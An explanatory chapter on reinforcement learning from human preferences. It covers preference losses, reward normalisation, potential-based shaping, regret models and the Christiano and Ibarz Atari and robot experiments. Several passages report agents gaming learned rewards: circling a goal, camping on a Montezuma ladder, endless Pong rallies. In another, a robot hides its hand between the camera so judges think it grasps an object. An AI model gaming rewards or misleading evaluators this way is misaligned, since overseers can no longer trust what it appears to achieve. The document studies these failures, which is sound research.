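Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 in clip 1 and 1 in clip 2. The probability that the judge prefers clip 1 is then 7.389 / (7.389 + 2.718), or 0.731.

The reward model trains by minimising the *cross-entropy loss*,

$$-\sum \left[\mu_1 \ln P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln P(2 \succ 1)\right],$$

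where the sum runs over all labelled pairs. The pair (μ₁, μ₂) is (1, 0) if the judge preferred clip 1, (0, 1) if the judge preferred clip 2, and (0.5, 0.5) for an indifferent label. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the judge preferred clip 1 and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if the judge preferred clip 2. An indifferent label gives the average of these, 0.813. It would give 0.693 if the two sums were equal, so indifferent labels pull the sums together.

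If the judge preferred clip 1, the slope of the loss with respect to S₁ is −0.269, and with respect to S₂ it is +0.269, so training raises the predicted reward of the steps in clip 1 and lowers that of the steps in clip 2. These changes are large when the prediction was wrong and small when it was confidently right. A single label does not show which step made the clip better, but over many labels, the steps that keep appearing in preferred clips end up with higher predicted rewards. Learning the reward still requires credit assignment, but over 25 steps instead of a whole game.

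People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better, but the formula's error probability falls towards zero as the difference between the sums grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, which changes the probability in the example to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708. The correction matters more for clear-cut pairs. If the sums differ by 10 and the judge picks the worse clip, the loss is about 10 without the correction and about 3 with it, so a single mistake affects the reward model less.

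### Why the learned reward needs normalising

If the clips are equally long, adding 5 to the predicted reward of every step raises both sums by the same amount. The difference between the sums doesn't change, so neither does any predicted preference. The labels therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the scale of the learned reward.

The size of the rewards is also unrelated to the units of the game score and depends instead on how consistently the judge chooses. If people pick one kind of clip over another 73% of the time, the fitted reward sums differ by about 1, and at 95% they differ by about 2.9, whether the true scores differ by one point or a thousand. When the labels never contradict each other, as with synthetic labels, a larger difference always fits slightly better, so the predictions keep growing until something else in the training limits them.

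Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. But the size of a policy-gradient update is proportional to the return, so rewards that are ten times larger act like a much higher learning rate. The scale can also drift during a run because the reward model keeps training. Christiano and colleagues therefore shift and rescale the learned reward to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 1, predictions of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, as do predictions of 20, 40 and 60.

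Normalising fixes the zero point by convention, which can cause problems in tasks where the agent's behaviour affects episode length. A constant added to every reward can make avoiding the goal forever the best policy, as with the faulty signal whose errors averaged 0.01 per step. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, point out that comparisons based on summed reward would be the same with or without the constant.

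Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing episodes of variable length. Their Atari agents received no signal when they lost a life or when a game ended, so each agent experienced a single endless game. This also kept the agents from learning about the task from when the game reset. For synthetic labels, the experimenters added a penalty where the game would have ended, except in Pong.

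### Ensembles and the choice of clips

A reward model trained on a few hundred labels can be badly wrong about clips unlike those in its training data. Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labels, and normalised their outputs before averaging them. Without normalisation, the model with the largest outputs would dominate the average. They also set aside about 37% of the data for each model to check for overfitting.

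An *ensemble* like this also gives a rough measure of uncertainty. Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that clip 1 is better. The average is 0.5, but the models disagree, so a label for this pair would show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three give 0.5, they agree that the clips are about equally good, and a label would probably be less useful. The program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and sent people the pairs with the most disagreement. (Other methods use this disagreement as an exploration bonus.)

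Christiano and colleagues call choosing pairs by the models' disagreement a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Disagreement measures uncertainty about a pair, but the answer may have little effect on what the agent does next. Christiano and colleagues say it would be better to choose pairs by the expected value of the information in the answer, but they left this for later work.

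### How the learned reward becomes denser

In the corridor with 20 junctions, suppose each clip shows the last five moves of an attempt, or the whole attempt if it was shorter, and a program labels pairs of clips using the true reward. Until an attempt succeeds, every clip has a reward of zero, so every label rates the two clips as equal. A learned reward of zero everywhere fits these labels perfectly, however many there are. With random play, only about one pair in 524,000 includes a successful attempt.

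Normalising could make things worse. The network's predictions would still have small, arbitrary differences between junctions, and rescaling them to a fixed standard deviation would magnify those differences, leaving the agent to train on something close to random reward. Christiano and colleagues report that ties never made up a large majority of their labels, even in Atari games with sparse rewards, but their seven games didn't include Montezuma's Revenge.

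Synthetic labels begin to help after the first success. The successful clip shows correct turns at junctions 16 to 20 and is labelled as better than every other clip. To fit these labels, the reward model must give the five turns a high total reward, but it can divide that total between them in different ways. It might put a reward of 1 on the last turn or 0.2 on each of the five. A common form of regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights. If the model has one weight per turn, this penalty is 1 for the first solution and 0.2 for the second, so training favours spreading the reward out. The agent now receives some learned reward for a correct turn at junction 16. Random play gets that far once in 65,536 attempts, but makes all 20 turns correctly only about once in a million.

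The extra reward is, strictly speaking, a mistake. An attempt that turns correctly at junctions 16 to 19 but fails at junction 20 earns nothing, so the program would rate its clip equal to a clip from the start of the corridor. With enough such labels, the learned reward would move back to the last turn. Generalising from rewarded clips can therefore help for a while, but a perfectly accurate reward model would be as sparse as the true reward.

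A person who can see a map of the corridor would prefer the attempt that got further, even if neither one reached the end. Two random attempts end at different junctions two thirds of the time, so most pairs produce a useful label from the start. The preferred clips contain more correct turns, and the reward model learns to reward them. Once the agent has learned the first four turns, its attempts differ at the fifth and later junctions, and new labels cover those. At each stage the agent only has to find the next correct turn, which it does half the time by chance. The number of attempts it needs therefore grows roughly in proportion to the length of the corridor, whereas without these labels it doubles with every junction.

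This depends on whether the person knows which way is forward and whether the reward model can distinguish the junctions. The agent must also vary its behaviour enough to produce attempts worth comparing.

The 2017 experiments include some signs of both effects. In the racing game Enduro, random play seldom gets past another car, but people tended to reward any progress towards passing one, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed A3C trained on the true reward. For a simulated robot called Ant, the experimenters asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and human labels worked significantly better than synthetic ones. Each of these human results comes from a single run. Across the simulated robots, agents trained on 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the reward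 model rewarded behaviour that usually came before high reward, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### Shaping that keeps the best policy the same

*Reward shaping* means adding reward for intermediate progress to make a task easier to learn. Designers did this by hand long before they used reward models, and it sometimes went wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) recounts a 1998 experiment in which an agent steered a bicycle and received reward for moving closer to a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles around the goal, because it earned reward whenever it moved closer and lost none when it moved away.

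Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. They give each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential* (Φ is the Greek letter phi). When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the true reward plus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

With potential-based shaping, the agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential Φ and loses reward when it moves back. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, in which the agent receives the value of Φ as reward at every step.

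Suppose the corridor agent could also step backwards. With a simple bonus of 0.1 for each step forward, it could earn reward forever by going back and forth between junctions 5 and 6. Now suppose the bonus is instead calculated from potentials of 0.5 at junction 5 and 0.6 at junction 6, with γ = 0.99. Going forward gives 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.094, and going back gives 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.105. After discounting, the total bonus for the round trip is about −0.01.

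The same cancellation works for any path. Over T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because the potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If we set the potential to zero at the end of an episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a task that never ends, the term with γ<sup>T</sup> shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total depends only on where the agent started. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. This is true for any choice of Φ, including a bad one.

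Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates include Φ. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at how good each state is. A good guess speeds up learning, and the agent can eventually correct a bad one by learning from the true reward.

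The most helpful potential is V*(s), the return from state s under the best policy. With γ = 0.9, this is 1 at junction 20 of the corridor and about 0.135 at junction 1. A correct turn then gives a total reward of zero at every junction. At junction 20, the true reward of 1 cancels the loss of a potential of 1. A wrong turn ends the attempt, so its total reward is about −0.135 at junction 1 and −1 at junction 20. The agent can therefore tell a right turn from a wrong one immediately, without reaching the end. Anyone who knew V* would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ is an estimate.

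According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a potential close to V* also steers epsilon-greedy exploration towards good states earlier, while a poor one can waste exploration and slow learning. According to the same slides, any shaping reward without this form can be exploited by the agent in some task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies the same.

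### Why a learned reward has no such guarantee

The cross-entropy loss measures only how well the predictions match the labels, so it doesn't force the learned reward to equal the true reward plus a potential-based term. The reward model can match the labels by giving high reward to any state that people like to see.

Suppose the corridor agent can wait at a junction, and the learned reward at each step is V*(s). The agent then receives 1 per step for as long as it waits at junction 20, the last one. If it finishes the corridor, it returns to junction 1, where it receives only 0.135. The best policy under this reward is therefore to walk to junction 20 and stay there. The agent would quickly learn to get through the first 19 junctions but would never collect the true reward.

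Marklund and colleagues show how this kind of reward could come from ordinary preference labels. They assume that a person judges a clip by the rewards in it plus the rewards expected after its last state, but that the reward model is trained as if only the rewards in the clip mattered. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between single moves from the same state, the learned reward is each state's value plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

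They also argue that even a small amount of mixing can cause failure. In their example, the agent starts in a common state and rarely leaves it. When it does, it reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step, and from there it can reach a goal with a large reward before returning to the common state. Suppose the goal's reward is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1% per step. An agent that always heads for the goal averages about 0.97 per step. But if the learned reward for the intermediate state is 5 instead of −1, the agent can earn a learned reward of 5 per step by staying there, compared with about 1.03 by heading for the goal. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

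Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this three-state example, and they acknowledge that their definition of mixing is probably too strict for real tasks. Still, they point to an agent from the 2018 Atari experiments playing Montezuma's Revenge. The learned reward made a ladder attractive, and the agent stayed at the top of it and never went on to get the key. The example has both features they consider dangerous, a valuable intermediate state that is easy to revisit and a goal that is hard to revisit.

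### Do people judge reward or regret?

How much any of this matters depends on what people actually judge when they compare clips. The 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues argues that they often judge how good the agent's decisions were. It measures this by *regret*, which is the return the agent gave up by not acting in the best way. If actions have predictable results and we ignore discounting, the regret of a clip is

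$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right].$$

The probability of preferring a clip follows the same formula as before, with minus its regret in place of its summed reward.

For example, suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One clip shows two steps towards the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model gives each an equal chance of being preferred. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the agent in the second used two steps to move away and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred. *SP3O* (2026) makes a similar point about tasks with a goal, where people usually prefer a clip that ends nearer the goal even if the summed rewards are equal.

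The two models can also predict opposite preferences. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher summed reward because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

To test the idea, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination gave a reward of 50, hitting a sheep gave −50, and ordinary moves gave small negative rewards. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 labels from 50 people. The regret model fit these labels better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, but neither model predicted individual choices very well. With small training sets of roughly 18 to 90 labels,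 the regret model produced near-optimal behaviour more often, while with much larger sets both models always produced it.

These people knew the reward function and had practised the game, so they were better able to recognise good decisions than someone judging an unfamiliar task. Even so, the result affects how we should read experiments with synthetic labels, because a program that compares the summed reward of short clips may be measuring something different from what people judge. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole runs instead of short clips partly for this reason. The two models give the same preferences if actions have predictable results and all runs start and end in the same states.

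### What regret implies for shaping

Most reward models assume summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what happens if people actually judge regret. The regret of a clip is the sum of the regrets of its individual moves, so a reward model that predicts a number for each state and action can fit the labels perfectly. The number it learns is the *optimal advantage*,

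$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

where Q* is the return from taking action a and then acting in the best way. This is zero for the best action in a state and negative for any other action.

It also equals the agent's average reward under potential-based shaping with Φ = V*. In the corridor, correct turns earn zero and wrong turns earn between −0.135 and −1, as before. Waiting at junction 20 earns −0.1 because it delays the reward by a step. If people judge by regret and the reward model learns it perfectly, the learned reward is dense and the best policy stays the same. Knox and colleagues suggest this may explain why the usual method works well despite a questionable assumption about people.

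Knox and colleagues tested how training on a learned advantage affects learning speed in 100 small grid tasks, using 100,000 synthetic labels based on regret. Q-learning, a standard value-based method, learned faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage. The agent could instead skip this training and choose the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, which Knox and colleagues consider the better approach.

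The guarantee no longer holds when the learned advantage contains errors. Suppose the agent can walk in a loop and the errors make one lap worth +0.01 instead of zero or less. With no discounting, it can earn unlimited reward by going round forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will instead try to end the episode, even in a task where it should keep going. In 1,080 runs, Knox and colleagues compared training on the learned advantage as a reward with choosing the action that had the highest learned advantage. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total reward predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding steps with zero reward after the end of each episode reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

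This more favourable result is compatible with that of Marklund and colleagues. If two clips start in the same state and actions have predictable results, the value of the starting state cancels out, and both theories of human judgement predict the same preferences. The results differ because of what the reward model can represent. A reward that depends only on the state has to make valuable states rewarding, so the agent can collect reward by staying in one. A reward that also depends on the action can be slightly negative for waiting there. The Atari reward model of Christiano and colleagues used the last four screens but not the action. Those screens captured some movement, so the model falls between the two cases, and neither proof applies directly.

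People's judgements can also be influenced. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tried to make people judge by either summed reward or regret in the delivery game. Both showing people the relevant number for each clip and teaching them to calculate it moved their choices in the intended direction. When people learned the method in one game and then judged another, training in summed reward still had an effect but training in regret did not. The experimenters suspect that regret was too tiring to work out in an unfamiliar game. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings.

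Labels that matched the model's assumptions more closely didn't always produce a better agent. Labels from people trained to judge regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's labels. Labels from people trained to judge summed reward fitted the summed-reward model better, but the reward functions learned from them performed comparatively poorly.

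## What did the first Atari experiments with human preferences show?

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested whether agents could learn to play Atari games from preferences alone. They used BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the same seven games on which Mnih and colleagues had introduced DQN. The agents trained only on the learned reward and never received the game score, so the results don't show whether preferences help an agent that also receives the score.

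### How the experimenters set up the comparison

All the agents trained with A2C for 50 million agent steps (200 million frames), but on different rewards. The baseline agents received the true reward, clipped to between −1 and 1. The other agents received rewards from models fitted to either synthetic labels or 5,500 human labels per game. The baseline and synthetic-label results are averages of three runs, while each game's human-label result comes from a single run.

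The paper is inconsistent about the number of synthetic labels used in the Atari experiments. The sentence that introduces the results gives 350, 700 and 1,400, which are the numbers for the simulated robots. But the discussion of individual games refers to runs with 3,300 labels, and the tests of individual parts of the method used 5,500. These larger numbers fit the paper's remark that human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels, since 3,300 is 40% less than 5,500.

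An Atari game displays its score, so a reward model could have learned to read it off the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore blacked out the score in all seven games, along with the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Apart from the baseline agents, the agents received no signal when they lost a life or a game ended. It is unclear whether the baseline agents did, because the paper's list of standard settings includes ending an episode whenever the agent loses a life.

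The first 500 comparisons in each run showed random play. The reward model trained on its early labels for 200 passes before the agent started learning, because an agent that follows an untrained reward model might get stuck in a bad policy. New labels then arrived at a falling rate, which had halved by 5 million frames. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, to give enough weight to the agent's current behaviour. In a run with 5,500 labels, the oldest 2,500 had dropped out by the end, including all those from random play.

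The contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging clips from it. They were told to pick the clip in which better things happened and to consider only what the clips showed, ignoring whether one agent had more lives or had reached a later level. They were to treat a clip in which the agent died as definitely bad, but a clip that began after the death as average play.

Following these instructions is close to judging clips by their summed reward, which is what the reward model assumes people do. A judge who followed them strictly would give no credit for starting a clip in a good position. The instructions don't specify how to judge a clip that ends in a promising position, and this turned out to matter in Enduro.

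Labelling was cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 labels took about five hours, or about $36 of work at the US minimum wage, and that a day of computing for one run cost about $25. The 5,500 comparisons in a run contain 275,000 agent steps, or 0.55% of the agent's experience.

### Results game by game

The experimenters' stated aim was to do nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward, using much less feedback. The table shows how close agents trained with synthetic labels came to that agent's performance. The middle column summarizes the guide that contractors used to judge the same games.

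| Game | Good and bad play, according to the guide | Synthetic labels compared with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Shoot enemy ships; don't get shot | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
| Pong | Get the ball past the opponent; don't let it past you | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest | Shoot fish and submarines, pick up divers; don't get hit or run out of air | Nearly equal in the end, but slower to learn |
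| Q*bert | Change the colour of blocks; don't jump off or run into enemies | Nearly equal in the end, but slower to learn |
| Space Invaders | Shoot enemy ships; don't get shot | Never equal, though the agent often passed the first level |
| Breakout | Hit the ball and break blocks; don't let the ball fall | Never equal; a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels |
| Enduro | Pass cars; don't get passed | Hard to learn from either |

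In most games, human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest several reasons. People make mistakes, and different contractors working on the same run may have judged by different standards. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, and if one labels hundreds of pairs in one sitting, those labels all come from one stage of the agent's training and cover a narrow range of situations.

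The clearest failure was Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks and changes their colour. With human labels, the agent never learned to complete the first level. The experimenters suggest that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge. Synthetic labels eventually worked on clips of the same length, so the clips contained enough information for a network to learn a useful reward. People probably couldn't make out enough in under two seconds of play, although a single failed run could also be bad luck.

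DeepMind's own summary was harsher. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Q*bert and Breakout. For Breakout, this is hard to reconcile with the original paper, which reports substantial improvement from synthetic labels, unless the remark refers only to the run with human labels.

In a later experiment, labels from people worked much better than synthetic labels on Breakout. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) trained agents on a fixed set of recorded play, with rewards learned from 2,000 comparisons per game. On Breakout, the agents scored an average of 33.5 with crowdsourced labels, 3.0 with synthetic labels, and 79.9 with the true reward. The paper suggests that people noticed details of play that a simple sum of rewards misses. But the scores with the true reward had a standard deviation of 42 over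 three runs, so the exact numbers are unreliable. On Pong, crowdsourced and synthetic labels scored almost the same, at 18.6 and 18.5, and both beat the true reward's 14.5.

### Enduro

Random play seldom overtakes a car in Enduro, and the baseline agent had difficulty learning the game. (The paper calls this baseline A3C when it discusses Enduro, although the agents used A2C.) The agent trained on human labels got a higher game score than the baseline, even though neither that agent nor its reward model had access to the score.

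Christiano and colleagues attribute this to what the contractors chose to reward. For example, one clip might show the agent's car speeding up behind another car, while a second shows it sitting still at the side of the road. The agent overtakes nothing in either clip, so a program that compares the true rewards rates them as equal. The contractors tended to prefer the approaching car, so the agent could learn from their preferences before it had overtaken anything. The guide for Enduro mentioned only passing and being passed, so the contractors seem to have added this shaping themselves.

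The agents trained on synthetic labels serve as a control. They used the same learning algorithm, kind of reward model and normalisation, and they also had difficulty with Enduro. This makes it less likely that the gain with human labels came from smoothing the reward or changing its scale, and more likely that it came from the content of the human judgements. Synthetic labels could teach the reward model about approaching another car only through clips in which the agent then passed it.

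One of the peer reviews that NIPS (2017) published with the paper gives a similar explanation. The reviewer suspected that people judge something closer to value than to reward, which produces a kind of shaping reward in the cases where preferences beat the true reward. The reviewer also asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one. An answer for Enduro would have helped, because a reward model that had learned to reward approaching other cars should predict high reward just before each pass. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) has videos with a bar showing the predicted reward at each moment, and describes the Enduro agent as working out how to recover from crashes. That fits the explanation, but it is only an impression from selected videos.

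This result is limited evidence because it comes from one game out of seven, and the human-label agent ran only once. The experiments also didn't include an agent trained on a hand-written bonus for speed or for closing in on other cars, which would have tested the explanation directly.

The agent's advantage also depends on which other agent we compare it with. Christiano and colleagues describe its Enduro results as comparable to those of DQN, which trains on the true reward, so some agents can learn from the game's score even though it is sparse. The human labels made up for a weakness in one algorithm that DQN overcame without labels. Leike and colleagues call the Enduro results superhuman, which is compatible with this, since an agent can beat people without beating DQN.

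The Enduro scores in *Uni-RLHF* are consistent with the idea that people's labels help mainly by guiding exploration. Its agents learned from recorded play, so they didn't have to discover how to overtake through random actions, and the advantage of people's labels disappeared. Agents averaged 191.5 with crowdsourced labels, 189.5 with synthetic labels and 196.9 with the true reward, with standard deviations between about 5 and 8. However, the two experiments differ in many other ways, including the learning algorithm and the number of labels.

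A public reproduction of the 2017 work, *learning from human preferences*, lists three milestones: a simple task of moving a dot, Pong with synthetic labels, and an Enduro agent trained with human labels to stay level with other cars. It doesn't list the agent that learned to pass cars, so it doesn't confirm that result.

Enduro is also the only one of the seven games in which the experimenters name exploration as the main obstacle. The seven don't include Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye or the other Atari games that are hardest to explore. In Enduro, a car that accelerates at random probably gets closer to other cars fairly often, so people have something to prefer from the start. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when random play produces almost nothing worth preferring.

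### Better rewards for simulated robots

The same paper also tested eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop or a four-legged one walk. These agents learned with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that, like PPO, limits how far the policy can change in one update. With 700 human or synthetic labels, agents did nearly as well on every task as agents trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as useful as synthetic labels and equally useful, except on Ant, where human labels were more useful.

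Training with 1,400 synthetic labels worked slightly better than training with the true reward. This is odd because a program computes the labels from the true reward, and they contain less information than it does. A NIPS reviewer argued that synthetic labels should do strictly worse, asked for a more rigorous analysis, and was not satisfied by the explanation that the learned reward was smoother.

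Christiano and colleagues are more cautious on this point in the published version than in the preprint. They still suggest better shaping as an explanation, but add that the difference may come from subtle changes in the relative scale of rewards, or from the entropy term that discourages a policy from becoming certain too early. They added this term for agents training on the learned reward because a changing reward calls for more exploration. If the baseline agents didn't have the same term, some of the gain could be due to extra exploration rather than the shape of the reward.

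The Atari experiments make the learned and true rewards easier to compare, because the experimenters scaled the learned reward so that they could use the same learning rate and entropy term for both.

Human labels had their clearest advantage on Ant, the four-legged robot. The guide for this task told contractors to put standing upright first. If neither robot was upright, they were to prefer the one whose centre was higher. Speed to the right mattered only if both robots were upright or neither was. A robot that has fallen over can't walk, so this ordering gives it a useful first goal. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues report that this simple, hand-written bonus was less useful.

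Ant and Enduro both suggest that human labels can provide helpful shaping, but it came from different people in each task. On Ant, the experimenters decided in advance that standing mattered most, and the contractors applied that rule. Somebody who knows this much about a task could also try writing a better bonus by hand. On Enduro, the contractors seem to have recognised progress without a rule for it, which is closer to what we would need when nobody knows how to write the reward. According to OpenAI, people sometimes shape the reward better than whoever wrote the environment's reward.

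### Comparisons or direct prediction of reward

Christiano and colleagues tested whether a learned reward needs comparisons between clips to work by training a reward model without them. A program gave the model the true total reward of each clip, and the model learned to predict these totals by minimising the squared error. If one clip earned three points and another earned one, the model received both numbers, whereas a preference label would have recorded only that the first clip was better.

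On the simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from total rewards. The experimenters think this is because reward sizes vary a lot in these tasks, which makes exact totals hard to predict, while a comparison needs only the order. On Atari, they clipped the rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only whether a reward was positive, negative or zero. The two methods performed significantly differently on individual games, but neither was consistently better. The Atari results are averages of three runs (two in one case) with 5,500 synthetic labels.

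Both versions train a network on whole clips, so in both the network can spread reward over the steps in a clip and generalise to similar screens. If comparisons themselves made a learned reward easier to learn from, the version trained on them should have done consistently better on Atari too, but it didn't. When an agent learns faster from a learned reward in these games, the more likely reasons are that the network has smoothed the reward or that the judges knew something the score leaves out.

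On Enduro, the evidence suggests that human feedback helped because of what the judges knew, rather than because they compared clips. When the agent passes no cars in either of two clips, a program that compares them reports a tie, and a program that reports totals gives both a zero. Neither label shows in which clip the agent was getting closer to passing a car. A person can provide this information, and could in principle do so by scoring each clip. However, people compare clips more consistently than they score them, especially on the robot tasks and on goals that have no score. The experiment with totals didn't test this advantage because no people took part in it.

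On the robot tasks, the experimenters also tried comparing single frames instead of clips, and found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. They didn't run this test on Atari, where the reward model always takes four consecutive screens as input.

### What happened when the labels stopped

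In another test, the reward model received all 5,000 of its labels before the agent began to learn. This is nearly as many as in an ordinary run, so the main difference was which behaviour the labels covered.

This version led to endless rallies in Pong, probably because of the early labels. An untrained player loses almost every rally, so its clips mostly differ in whether it has just lost a point. A reward model can learn from these clips that losing a point is bad, but few of them show the player winning one. An agent that maximises this reward learns to return the ball, but it gets little extra reward for hitting it past the opponent.

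Leike and colleagues describe the rallies as reward hacking. The reward model may overestimate the reward in situations it has had no feedback on, and the agent then learns to seek them out. If labelling continued, a person would see clips of the rallies and could prefer clips in which the agent wins a point, which would lower the reward for keeping the ball in play.

The problem matters for exploration because an agent that explores well reaches unfamiliar situations faster. A fixed set of labels then goes out of date sooner, which makes new labels more necessary.

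### Goals without a score

The method is mainly meant to teach tasks that have no score, and matching a known score is a way to test it. Christiano and colleagues tried three tasks without scores and gave the feedback themselves. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. A two-legged running robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons.

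The third task used Enduro again, but the goal was to stay level with other cars. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames, the agent stayed almost exactly even with other moving cars for much of each episode, although changes in the background confused it. The game and the kind of learning algorithm were the same as before, but a different preference produced a driver that avoids overtaking, which shows how directly the labels control what the agent does.

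OpenAI also compared training the backflip from human preferences with training it on a hand-written reward. Its researchers spent two hours writing a formula that combined the robot's height, its rate of backward rotation and other measurements. The robot trained on this formula learned to flip, but they considered the result much less elegant than the one from human feedback. This is their own judgement of two videos, since there is no true reward for comparing the backflips.

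Wrong labels are also harder to notice without a true reward. In another experiment, OpenAI used human feedback to train a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The people judging the clips couldn't tell how far away the hand was, so they rewarded what looked like a grasp. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the image to make depth easier to judge.

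## Do preferences help in the Atari games that are hardest to explore?

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues extended the Atari experiments to three hard-exploration games: Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Agents trained only on preference labels made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. Agents that also learned from recordings of an expert player scored in these games, because the recordings led them to places where there was something to compare.

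### How the 2018 agents learned

The other six games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest. The experimenters left out Space Invaders because they had no *demonstrations* (recordings of a person playing) for it. An expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes of each game they used. The five recordings of Montezuma's Revenge total about 20 minutes and average 33,220 points.

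The agents learned with DQfD (deep Q-learning from demonstrations), a method that Hester and colleagues had built on DQN. It keeps the demonstrations in the agent's store of past moves permanently, while the agent's own older moves drop out. It also adds a term to the loss that pushes the agent to value the expert's action above the others:

$$J_E = \max_a\left[Q(s,a) + m(a)\right] - Q(s,a_E).$$

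Here a<sub>E</sub> is the expert's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 1 for any other. Suppose the expert jumps, and the agent's estimates are 0.3 for jumping and 0.5 for walking left, the highest of the other actions. The loss is 0.5 + 1 − 0.3 = 1.2, and it reaches zero only when the estimate for jumping is at least 1 higher than the estimate for every other action. This term needs no reward, so the agent can start copying the expert before anyone has labelled a clip.

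Training had four stages:

1. The agent trains on the demonstrations.
2. It plays the game, and a judge labels 500 pairs of clips from this play.
3. The reward model trains on the labels, and the agent trains on the demonstrations again, this time with learned rewards.
4. The agent plays and learns for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps. The judge labels more clips as training goes on, and the reward model trains further after each round.

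The reward model was similar to the one from 2017, but the experimenters used a single network instead of three and picked clips at random. They had tried picking clips by the disagreement between several networks, but this worked no better and slowed training.

They compared four setups:

| Setup | Demonstrations | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Yes | None |
| Preferences alone | No | Synthetic |
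| Demonstrations and preferences | Yes | Synthetic or human |
| Demonstrations, preferences and automatic labels | Yes | Synthetic, plus automatic labels that prefer the expert's clips |

Each setup with preferences used up to 6,800 labels, and the experimenters repeated it with a half, a quarter and a sixth as many. They ran each experiment with synthetic labels three times. Contractors supplied human labels for the full and half schedules, and the experimenters ran each of those experiments once.

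### Why preferences alone failed

Without demonstrations, agents played no better than random on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, no matter how many labels they received. On Hero, extra labels didn't help. The games are hard for different reasons. Bellemare and colleagues classify all three as hard to explore, but they list Hero as having dense rewards and the other two as having sparse rewards.

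To see why sparse rewards cause trouble here, suppose that a clip contains a reward with probability q, and that all rewards are equally large. A program that compares the clips by true reward states a preference only if exactly one of them contains a reward. This happens with probability

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)q = 2q(1-q).$$

All other pairs get an indifferent label. The table shows how many labels would express a preference.

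| Chance that a clip contains a reward (q) | Preferences in the first 500 labels | Preferences in 6,800 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 1,224 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 135 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
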